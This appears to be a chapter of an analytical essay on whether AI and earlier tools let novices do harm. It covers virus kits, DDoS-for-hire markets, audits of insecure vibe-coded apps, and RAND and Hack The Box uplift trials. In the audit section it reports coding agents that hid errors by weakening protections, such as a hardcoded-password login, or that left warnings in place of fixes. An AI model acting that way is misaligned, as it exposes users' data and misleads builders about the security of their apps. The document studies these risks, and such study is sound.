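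De Wit's claim of ignorance is only partly convincing. In the weeks before the outbreak, he had posted another virus's source code to an online discussion group (Internet News, 2001, *Creator of 'Onthefly' Worm Identified*), though that doesn't prove he wrote it. The court found that he was "not a layman" in computer viruses, since he worked in a computer store and, by his own account, had collected about 7,200 of them (Blincoe, 2001, *Kournikova virus kiddie gets 150 hours community service*). He may well have been unable to write the worm himself, but he was a hobbyist who knew where to find a kit, so his success is weak evidence about what an ordinary office worker would have managed, or wanted to try.

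Cluley (2011), in *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm*, credits the worm's success to the choice of a sports star known in every country, an idea that also didn't come from the kit. Smitshoek says the worm entered more than 50 large companies within half a day, and Lambers (2001) says it went on to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. It threatened to overload email systems but didn't damage stored data (Pinsent Masons, *Confession by author of Anna Kournikova virus*). Security companies released dozens of fixes within hours (Bekker, 2001, *Security Companies Quickly Defeated Kournikova*). The FBI could document only $166,827 of damage, at 55 firms, although Cluley suspects that many others were too nervous to come forward. De Wit received 150 hours of community service.

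Days after the outbreak, the kit's author removed it from his website because a television station had mentioned his alias (Lemos and Alijo, 2001, *"Anna" virus toolkit pulled from Net*). This can't have reduced the supply much, since Smitshoek counted more than 100 virus generators on the internet. Smitshoek expected many more worms of this kind. Ten years later, Cluley thought malicious software had become nastier for a different reason. Its authors had begun to avoid attention and go after money.

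### Attacks by subscription

Many buyers of criminal tools couldn't get them to work. According to Hughes and colleagues, helping these buyers grew into a business, and running the tools for them and charging for access eventually became more profitable. Customers of such a service don't need to build, configure or understand the tool.

Researchers know most about services that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and that about $20 buys unlimited use. The customers include teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock opponents offline. Many wrongly believe this is legal. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and is often too weak to bring down a major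 site, but it can cut off a home connection. Studies of leaked databases and test purchases attribute hundreds of thousands of attacks a year to these services.

Payment companies and police have tried several ways of shrinking the market, and Vu and colleagues compare the results.

| Action | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal closes the services' accounts, 2017 | Revenue drops significantly | Services switch to cryptocurrency |
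| UK police buy search adverts warning that attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stay flat while those on other countries rise | About six months, ending shortly after the adverts stop |
| Police seize 15 web addresses, December 2018 | Attacks fall | A few weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | Attacks fall by 20–40% worldwide | At most about six weeks |
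| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

One DDoS-for-hire service whose address the FBI seized in 2018 was back among the world's million most popular websites within three days, using a new address registered six months earlier (*DDoS Hide & Seek*, 2019). The 2022 seizures did more lasting damage to individual businesses. Of the 48 services affected, 23 never returned, and the rest drew 80–90% fewer visits at their new addresses. But other small services opened, and the number of attacks recovered after an initial fall. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

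The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and appear to have held demand down for longer than any of the seizures. They reached people as they were looking for an attack to buy, and told them something many didn't know. The adverts' apparent success suggests that a good share of the customers were casual offenders whom a warning could put off. But similar adverts in other European countries had mixed, short-term effects, so the British result may have been luck.

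Some of these customers did become more capable over time. Vu and colleagues note that many people who run such services started as customers. But running one mostly takes business skills and a willingness to break the law for a modest income, which may be why most customers never do it.

### What cybercriminals have done with AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that generative AI had changed any of this. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. They later added a smaller sample that runs to July 10, 2026.

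Researchers studying cybercrime considered two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses a set of AI agents to do the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI coding tools let more beginners in but leave the business much as it was. The researchers found less change than either scenario described. Beginners got little out of the tools, because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted with less trouble. Experienced users told beginners they would need to know some programming to notice when the AI's code was wrong. Several sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, but the apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions.

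People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary code that any business might need. Criminals began using Anthropic's Claude for this in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing the code had evidently not been their main obstacle.

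AI mattered more in schemes that rely mainly on text and pictures, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. This is largely scale uplift, since the same people had run these schemes for years with stock photographs and prepared scripts. AI also partly undermined their gains, as some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead and that everyone else had grown more suspicious.

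The study by Hughes and colleagues is the best available evidence on ordinary cybercriminals, but it covers only forums that anyone can join, so it would miss organized groups that communicate in private. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made a big difference, somebody would by now be selling tools or tutorials on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. This is a good argument about methods that people want to sell, but it is weaker for someone who uses AI to build a single tool for personal use, since that person needs neither a seller nor a forum. The data also cover only about six months after AI coding became common among criminals, and coding agents have improved since.

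### Did more builders mean more harm?

In both offices and crime, each new tool brought in more people. Office workers began building programs themselves, and one company might have hundreds of people doing so where it once had a few specialists. In crime, most of the newcomers became customers. A teenager who rents an attack can now do harm, but still can't build anything and depends on someone who can.

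Accidental harm probably grew roughly in proportion to how much people built. If beginners and experienced builders make mistakes at about the same rate, twice as many spreadsheets should contain about twice as many errors. A single mistake could also do more harm as the tools reached more data. A wrong formula in a departmental budget misleads a few managers, but a wrong setting on a state's health portal exposed the data of three-quarters of a million people. The evidence supports premise 3 fairly well for accidents, although most errors were trivial and nobody is known to have exploited most of the Power Apps exposures.

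Deliberate harm became more common, but the typical attack became less serious. Hughes and colleagues describe early cybercrime as a small number of very disruptive attacks by skilled people. The services that followed led to many cheap attacks, most of which did little damage individually. Serious crime didn't disappear, but amateurs probably weren't responsible for much of its growth. The same market let professionals specialize, with some breaking into computers and others renting out networks of hijacked machines, so people who were already capable may have gained the most.

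Changing defaults seems to have prevented accidents better than training did. Microsoft's written warning and the government bodies' security reviews did not prevent the Power Apps exposure, whereas the new default applied to every new portal without anyone having to learn about it. The comparison is imperfect because UpGuard published no count of open portals before and after the change. With spreadsheets, hundreds of hours of practice had no measurable effect on error rates, but having a second person look at the spreadsheet seemed to help.

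The record on email is less clear. In May 2000 the Love Bug, a worm disguised as a love letter, spread worldwide and drew a great deal of publicity. Internet News reported that the research firm IDC later found 37% of corporate email users would still open a message titled "I Love You" from someone they knew. Yet Pinsent Masons took the Kournikova worm's smaller spread as a sign that people had become more careful and that offices had improved their security. Both changes may have happened at once, so it's impossible to say how much the warnings contributed.

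Giving people information worked best in the British adverts, which addressed a much simpler gap in knowledge. People can act immediately on learning that an attack is illegal, but employees who learn about access rules have to apply them correctly to every new application, including ones that look nothing like the examples in the course.

### How far coding agents resemble kits

Like a no-code tool, a kit offers only the functions that an expert built into it. For the job it was designed to do, that makes it a better choice than a coding agent. De Wit's worm worked the first time, without debugging. Where a ready-made tool exists, AI may provide little uplift over it, which is probably why beginners on the forums kept using old scripts.

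A coding agent has an advantage where no kit exists. Nobody would sell a tool for copying the customer list from one particular wholesale firm's database, because only a few people could use it, but a dishonest clerk at that firm could ask an agent to write one. The forums provide little evidence about this kind of crime, since their members mostly use mass-produced methods against strangers.

Kits also made defenders' work easier. Every virus from the Argentine teenager's kit contained his birthday, according to Lemos and Alijo. Security companies rely heavily on such repeated patterns. Hughes and colleagues expect AI to make malicious material more varied and so harder to recognize. If they are right, fixes for an amateur's worm might take longer than the few hours they took in 2001.

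A kit's author loses control of it once someone downloads a copy, just as the maker of an open-weight model does. A coding agent that runs on its maker's computers is more like an attack service, because the police can go to the company behind it. That company also has a lawful business to protect, so it is much less likely than an attack service to reopen under another name three days later.

The difference between fixed functions and new code also affects how easily a platform can prevent accidents. Microsoft could correct the Power Apps problem for all new portals at once because they all used the same kind of list. It could not do the same for the insecure code that some builders later added themselves. When an AI writes new code and access rules for each application, a platform can still set safe defaults for the parts it supplies, but it has to inspect the rest one application at a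 time.

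## Insecure applications that employees build by mistake

The most detailed evidence on what vibe coders put on the public internet comes from Deng and colleagues, who inspected 200 vibe-coded applications one by one.

### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that coding agents leave, such as the settings folder that Anthropic's Claude Code keeps inside a project or Lovable's name in a page's code, and found 74,800 projects. They removed projects that were tiny, huge, undocumented or only meant as tutorials, which left 38,078. Their 90% rule for vibe coding reduced this to 9,041, of which 984 were live web applications. They drew their 200 applications at random from those 984.

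The researchers then had two coding agents audit each application, once with each of two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging reports of the same flaw left 2,125. Another AI agent traced whether an outsider could exploit each flaw, tried a harmless probe on the live site, and rejected all but 1,287. Two of the researchers independently checked the remainder and kept a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186. Almost nine in ten of the original reports were duplicates or failed a check, which is a good reason to distrust raw scanner counts.

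Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use). Given the sample size, the true share among the 984 is probably between 86% and 94%. The median number of vulnerabilities among those 182 applications was six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity and only 9.36% low. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed.

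A clerk's tool would be small, but it could still have flaws. The 15 applications with at most 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each and had more flaws per line than the larger ones.

A critical flaw in an application that nobody uses does no harm, so the 91% doesn't measure what share of the systems were hazardous. Some of the 200 clearly were, including a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

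### Why the builder can't see a missing access rule

The most common problem was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. A login controls who can enter an application, and access control limits what each user can see and do once inside. If an application has a login but no access rules, anyone who logs in can open every record. Some applications have no login either.

Suppose a customer logs in to the clerk's delivery tracker and sees two parcels, both correctly theirs. The database may be releasing only that customer's records, which is safe, or it may be releasing every record to anyone who asks while the page displays only two, which is not. The screen looks the same either way. About 77% of the access-control flaws that Deng and colleagues found were in code that runs on the server, where the builder has nothing to look at.

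Ordinary use won't reveal that a rule is too loose, because everyone can still do their work and nobody phones to complain. When a rule is too strict, a driver gets an error message and complains, and the clerk asks the AI to fix it. Weeks of such fixes can therefore make an application steadily more open. The clerk could catch the most obvious cases by logging in as an invented customer and trying to access someone else's delivery, but only a person who already suspects the problem would think of that.

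Many employees also don't think strangers could reach an internal tool. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* describes how a tool that is "just for our team" ends up at a public web address because publishing takes one click. In the same article, Tom Levi of the security company CYE says that employees may connect an entire folder when the tool needs only five fields. This makes any later mistake more damaging.

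### Where the flaws came from

Deng and colleagues examined the code and history of each flaw to find its cause, then sorted the causes into three classes.

Knowledge defects, where the agent or the user missed a security requirement, account for 752 flaws (63.4%). In one project, the agent saved backup copies of the database among the project's files and relied on the user to leave them out of the public version. The user published everything, including people's names and email addresses. An experienced developer excludes such files out of habit, but a clerk may not know they exist. In most of these cases, the user's request left out a necessary precaution, such as checking permissions on the server, and the agent didn't add it.

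Objective defects (274 flaws, 23.1%) arise when an agent puts a working result ahead of a safe one. For example, one agent made an error in a login system disappear by adding a second login with a password written into the code. A hundred flaws came from repairs like this, in which the agent removed a visible fault by weakening a protection.

Memory defects are the smallest class (160 flaws, 13.5%). They occur when a security task comes up during development but is forgotten as the project grows. One agent wrote a login page before the database had anywhere to store passwords, and left a note in the code to add the password check later. The application went live without the check. In another project, the agent protected a new set of functions but left 11 older ones unprotected.

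Professionals can forget a note too, but half of the projects in the larger collection had their first and last changes less than nine days apart, which left little time for the tests a software department usually runs.

### What better prompts and agent software fixed

To test whether these flaws were avoidable, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They compared eight set-ups and ran each three times on every task, 1,680 runs in total. The standard set-up used the middle model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and a short request in a non-expert's words.

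| Change from the standard set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent software includes a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

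Adding three words about production to the prompt more than halved the rate of insecure applications, and a clerk could type them as easily as an engineer. Asking the agent to check its own work made a difference of only four runs in 210, which could easily be chance.

In this experiment, professional-sounding requests with detailed technical instructions produced much less secure code than plain requests, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less judgment of its own. This counts against the idea that non-programmers get insecure code because they don't know how to ask. But a real professional might also have read the resulting code, and the experiment did not include that step.

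Neither of the two best changes worked on every problem. The security instructions reduced the rate of flaws caused by unstated requirements from 24.2% to 9.1%, but did not change how often unfinished tasks went unnoticed. Results also varied between identical runs. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, the flaw appeared in only some of the three attempts, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

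Reducing the rate of each flaw lowers the risk for a whole application by a smaller proportion. If an application has six independent opportunities for a flaw, cutting the rate for each from 25.7% to 11.0% lowers the chance of at least one flaw from 83% to 50%. Real applications may have fewer flaws than these rates suggest, because the 70 tasks were all ones on which an agent had already failed.

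In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk in its record of its work. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. These notes may help a developer who reads comments, but vibe coders by definition do not read them.

### The Lovable flaw

In March 2025, Matt Palmer discovered that applications built on Lovable often lacked secure rules about who could read which rows of a database (Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). Strangers could see users' data and insert false data. The US record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), covers applications that Lovable generated up to mid-April of that year. Spain's national cybersecurity institute rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

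According to NIST, Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. That arrangement is normal for a software company, but much less reasonable for a clerk, who has accepted responsibility for rules that the AI wrote and the clerk has never seen.

Lovable responded to the criticism by adding a scan that ran before an application was published. But Semafor reported that, according to the vulnerability report, the scan checked only whether access controls were switched on, not whether they were set up correctly. Even experienced developers can set them up incorrectly. A clerk whose application passed the scan could have trusted it more even though it was still insecure.

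The German security firm Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects captured in a public web archive between December 2025 and September 2026. It examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase, a widely used online database service. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Lovable-Apps* that 24,664 of these sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Much of this could be harmless, because a shop, for example, wants strangers to see its products. But the firm also found email addresses in 7,403 projects, and more than 200,000 chat messages.

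An automatic classifier flagged roughly 4,000 of the projects as exposing private material, including images of passports (Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak*, 2026). Ganglani describes these as 15.9% of all the projects that used Supabase, but that percentage fits the 24,664 that sent records. The flagged projects are between 11% and 12% of all 34,545 that used Supabase. Some of the projects may predate Lovable's changes in 2025, so the figure can't show how often newer applications expose private material.

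### How a low rate produces many leaks

Red Access told Axios in May 2026 that a wider search had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. "Assets" could include anything from a payroll tool to a one-page advertisement.

5,000 ÷ 380,000 ≈ 1.3%

Red Access's later article for The Hacker News (2026) gives a lower figure. About 5,000 assets "looked corporate", and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget reports the same split. If it is right, about 0.5% of all assets and 40% of the corporate-looking ones held sensitive data. The second rate is more relevant to an employer, although it excludes applications that staff kept private.

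Even a 0.5% rate produces many leaks because people now build so many applications. If 11% of Lovable's 170,000 new projects a day go live, as in the GitHub collection, and 0.5% of those expose sensitive data, that platform alone adds more than 90 leaks a day, or about 34,000 a year. These rates come from different groups of applications, so the result is only a rough estimate. A single company with 500 public applications and the same 0.5% rate has a 92% chance of at least one leak, if the mistakes are independent.

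Axios checked several of the exposed applications itself. One listed a health company's active clinical trials across the UK, another held a cabinet supplier's unedited conversations with customers, and a third showed a Brazilian bank's internal finances. Red Access also found conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. These cases show that serious leaks exist, but they can't confirm the total.

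The platforms objected to how Red Access had counted. Base44 said that the firm had withheld the web addresses needed to check its findings, and that the owners of two supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that people are supposed to be able to visit a public application. Both objections are fair, and they matter most for the 380,000 figure, which includes whatever was public, whether or not it was public by mistake.

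The security firm Escape had run a similar scan in 2025. Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 applications, along with over 400 exposed secrets, such as access keys, and 175 cases of exposed personal data, some of it medical. That is about 0.36 vulnerabilities per application, compared with the 5.9 that Deng and colleagues found. The difference is probably due more to the methods than to the applications. Escape examined the applications from outside without trying to break anything, and left out sites it could identify as health-related or educational, while Deng and colleagues had the source code.

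UpGuard, which uncovered the Power Apps exposure in 2021, reported in September 2026 that anyone could read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, writes that UpGuard blamed the exposure on applications designed by AI coding agents. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports that UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites and that 9,104 of the open databases held personal data.

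| Who looked | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access | 380,000 public assets | More than 2,000 with sensitive data | 0.5% |
| UpGuard | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 9,104 open databases with personal data | 3% |
| Escape | 5,600 applications | 175 cases of exposed personal data | At most 3% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | About 4,000 exposing private material | 11–12% |
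| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications, with source code | 128 with an access-control flaw | 64% |

The share of vibe-coded applications that researchers find insecure rises when they look more closely and when they study applications that are more likely to hold data. It also depends on what they count, since an access-control flaw may expose nothing of value. No single percentage therefore describes how many vibe-coded applications leak, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which applications it is a percentage of.

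### Later incidents

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he had not written a line of its code and had left it all to an AI. The security firm Wiz then found a misconfigured database that let anyone read and change everything in it, including 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the tokens that programs use to prove their identity (wiwi's *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, 2026). But the founder may know how to program, so even this case doesn't establish what an untrained builder does.

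Grok Build, Elon Musk's coding agent, drew attention in November 2026. *Grok Build*, by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, reports that strangers could open more than 35,000 applications made with the agent, many of them containing customer data. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, Fadilpašić (2026) blames the default options, as UpGuard did with Power Apps five years earlier.

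Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, attributes the breach to AI-generated code that went live without adequate testing. Trained developers can also skip tests, especially when code is generated quickly and appears to work.

### Did inexperience cause the flaws?

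None of these studies shows that employees without technical training built the faulty applications. Deng and colleagues could tell that an AI had written the code, but not who had asked for it. Their sample may lean toward programmers, because GitHub is a programmers' site and people operate Claude Code by typing commands into a text window. The sample also probably contains few internal company tools, since most firms don't publish theirs.

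The researchers analyzed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found that vulnerabilities were about equally widespread in both. If Claude Code's users are better programmers on average, their skill did little to prevent vulnerabilities, presumably because they hadn't used it to read the code. But nobody measured either group's skill, so the results could also be similar because the two groups had similar training.

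Professionals do make such mistakes. Coding agents at 343 technology firms, which presumably employ people who understand access rules, put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories. Some of the screenshots showed customer records or unreleased features (Corvin's *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, 2026).

To isolate the effect of inexperience, researchers would need to give the same job to office workers with an AI, programmers with the same AI, and programmers without one, then audit all the results in the same way. Deng and colleagues had no such comparison group. Broken access control appeared in 64% of the vibe-coded applications, and in 3.74% of applications in the figures they cite from OWASP, an organization that tracks web security. The researchers warn against concluding that the vibe-coded applications are 17 times worse, because OWASP's figures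 cover different applications and come from different detection methods.

The closest comparisons with human-written code concern changes to existing code. IBM cites an analysis of open-source projects in which changes made with AI had 2.74 times as many security issues as those made by people alone. TechTarget quotes figures from the security company Apiiro, in which developers using AI shipped code three to four times faster but generated about ten times as many security findings. If both figures refer to the same period, that is roughly three times as many findings for the same amount of code. This is moderately good evidence that AI-written code is less secure than human code, but it is of little use for judging what clerks and other employees who aren't developers would build, because the people compared were mostly developers.

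Of the 5,000 corporate applications that Red Access found, 40%, or 2,000, exposed sensitive data. Without a comparison group of professionals, it is unclear how many of those leaks were due to who built the applications. Suppose professionals had built the same 5,000. If 5% of theirs had exposed sensitive data, 1,750 of the 2,000 leaks would be due to who built them. If 20% had, the number would be 1,000, and if professionals in the same hurry had done no better, it would be zero. These rates for professionals are hypothetical.

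Another reason for caution is that Red Access and Escape both profit if employers are alarmed. Red Access ended its article in The Hacker News by offering readers a free audit with its product, and Escape sells scanners of the kind it used. This does not prove that either exaggerated, and Escape lists the biases in its sample and argues that its cautious method missed many flaws. But the academic audit deserves more weight because it does not come from a company that sells scanners.

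### The reply that exposure matters whoever is at fault

If a patient's conversation with a doctor is on the open internet, the patient has the same problem whether a receptionist or a software engineer put it there. On this view, the missing comparison is a matter for researchers, and an employer who finds such an application should close it before asking about the builder's training.

The reply is right about premise 3, which requires only that some of the newly able people cause harm, not that they be worse than professionals. If a firm's programmers publish 20 applications and its other staff add 400, the other staff will probably account for most of the leaks even if they are just as careful. Many of those 400 would never have existed without AI, because the requests would have stayed in the engineering queue or staff would have kept using spreadsheets. Spreadsheets leak too, but a file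 on an office drive doesn't usually appear in Google's results, whereas many of the applications Red Access found did.

It is less certain how much harm has followed. The scans counted the data that strangers could read, which may be far more than anyone took, as was apparently the case with Power Apps. Many of the exposed applications contained nothing that would seriously hurt anyone. Still, a person's medical history can't be made private again once a stranger has copied it, and the builder may never learn of the copying. It is therefore reasonable to accept premise 3 for accidents, at least where applications hold sensitive data about other people.

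How an employer should respond depends on what causes most of the flaws. If it is inexperience, letting only trained staff publish applications would make each one safer. If it is the AI and the platform's settings, the same rule would leave each application about as likely to leak data as before. There would still be fewer leaks, but mainly because the firm would have far fewer applications, including fewer useful ones.

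## Whether AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks in controlled trials

Premise 2 holds for cyberattacks only if lack of skill stopped most would-be intruders. If it did, untrained people should do clearly better at attacks when they have AI. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some novices and not to others, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call a human uplift study. They usually assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise, the group with AI might do better only because keener or more able people had chosen to use it.

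### RAND's randomized trial

The research organization RAND ran a controlled trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The researchers reported results separately for novices and for "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

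The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people try to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text that proves they succeeded. Three of the challenges covered a complete attack, from the first look at the target to the final goal.

Across all three attacks and every skill level, AI generally did not raise completion rates by a statistically significant amount, so chance could explain the differences. Completion rates on the easiest attack were 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

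The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and about half of them finished the easiest attack, the gap between the groups would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. A trial of that size would miss a real improvement of 18 points more than half the time. It is also unclear how much the number of people capable of an attack grew, because 18 points would nearly triple a completion rate of 10% but raise a rate of 60% by less than a third.

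The trial was also too small to rule out a low success rate on the harder attacks. If chatbots had enabled 5% of novices to complete one, a group of 40 would have two successes on average and a 13% chance of none. As in the invented firm, even a 5% success rate can add many capable people. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent attackers, but it can't show that they had this effect on very few, which matters more when millions of people have access.

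### Help with starting and help with finishing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. The alternative is "execution" uplift, which improves performance on every task, including the difficult ones near the end.

The difference matters if every step has to succeed, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, about 3% of novices would finish. If AI guaranteed success at the first step and changed nothing else, about 6% would finish. If AI instead raised the chance at every step to 75%, about 24% would. The 6% figure is probably too high for onboarding uplift, because novices who need AI to complete the first step are likely to be less skilled than those who complete it alone,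 and so more likely to get stuck at the second.

Motivation may matter as much as knowledge. A beginner who gives up after 20 minutes is harmless, no matter what they might have learned by the end of the day. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep fixing known weaknesses and also to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The speed comparison is less reliable than the one for completion because it leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, including them would make the AI group slower on average and hide part of the benefit to the rest.

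Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused by a model, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the chatbots together with their safeguards. Novices using a model that never refused might have done somewhat better, but refusals probably don't explain the failures on the harder attacks, since half of the AI group had no requests refused.

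### The retest with a coding agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND reported a very different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved all the challenges used in the trial.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | A coding agent, prompted by researchers |
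| AI | Chatbots, the newest from August 2025 | Agent with publicly available models, as of April 2026 |
| Time | Eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Fees for using the models | Not comparable | Under $20 for all the challenges together |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | Agent solved them all |

The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and otherwise intervened little, mainly when a program hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in less than an hour.

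That conclusion is an inference, because the retest had no novice participants. A real novice might be unable to install the agent, fail to notice that a program has hung, or believe the agent when it wrongly reports success. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people would find installing the agent daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help them. Even if only one novice in ten overcame these problems, that would be a far higher share than in the trial, where hardly anyone completed the harder attacks.

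The cost and time figures are also slightly too low, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the same practice system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that the same could happen on real computers, where an organization that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may make the next one cheaper.

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of novices with coding agents since June 2026. Such a trial could randomly assign office workers to use no AI, a chatbot or an agent, with the same models for both AI groups and one day of work for everyone. Until someone runs one, we can only guess how much AI helps real beginners, although zero uplift seems very unlikely given the retest.

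### Why an agent can replace skill that a chatbot can't

A person who attempts an exercise with a chatbot has to copy its commands to the practice computer and decide which results to report back. When a suggestion fails, they have to work out whether the advice was wrong or they followed it incorrectly. Novices are bad at these tasks, so they apply only part of the chatbot's knowledge to the exercise.

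An agent does these tasks itself, so it helps at every step instead of mostly at the beginning. In the trial's terms, it turns onboarding uplift into execution uplift, which is skill uplift for people who could not have finished without it.

RAND's two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from this change, because the models also improved between them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a study at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, suggests that an agent alone was not enough. It followed a single novice, one of its two authors, who used an agent designed for security testing, mostly with two older Claude models, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. The novice solved four of five exercises from a national competition but had not solved the fifth after ten hours and 20 attempts.

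Schachner and Wachter compared these results with the answers of 29 people who had tried the competition the year before. The novice was faster than their average on two exercises and slightly slower on a third. On another exercise, the novice took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours, partly because the agent could not operate a necessary tool and the novice had to do that part by hand. A person without a technical background might have given up at that step.

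The novice did have such a background, as a computer science student with about six years of work in running and engineering computer systems, and was new only to hacking. The agent's developers also provided early access and support. This one person therefore resembles a programmer changing specialties more than the clerk at the wholesale firm.

The novice's account supports RAND's idea of onboarding. The novice said the main obstacle before the study was not knowing how or where to start, and that the agent helped by laying out possible approaches and breaking the problem into small steps. Afterwards, the novice reported being able to do beginner-level tasks without AI. If this is common, some people would keep the abilities they gained from a tool after losing access to it.

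### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND found gains of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, which fits the common claim that AI helps less skilled people more and so narrows the gap between them and experts. However, Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence as limited.

A much larger dataset comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. The organizer, Hack The Box, sells cybersecurity training and runs hacking competitions. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (about 46%) of the human-only teams.

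Hack The Box also compared the teams at different levels of the ranking.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate ÷ human teams' solve rate | AI teams' speed ÷ human teams' speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The advantage in solving challenges was largest when weaker teams were included, which supports leveling, but the advantage in speed was largest among the best teams, which counts against it. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported only half of this pattern in its headline. Hack The Box worries that beginners can't check an agent's work and may not learn much from it, but its figures do not show that AI made them solve fewer challenges.

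AI could have given beginners skill uplift and experts scale uplift. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team, so strong teams had little room to solve more and could gain mainly by finishing sooner. Weaker teams could gain by solving challenges they would otherwise have failed.

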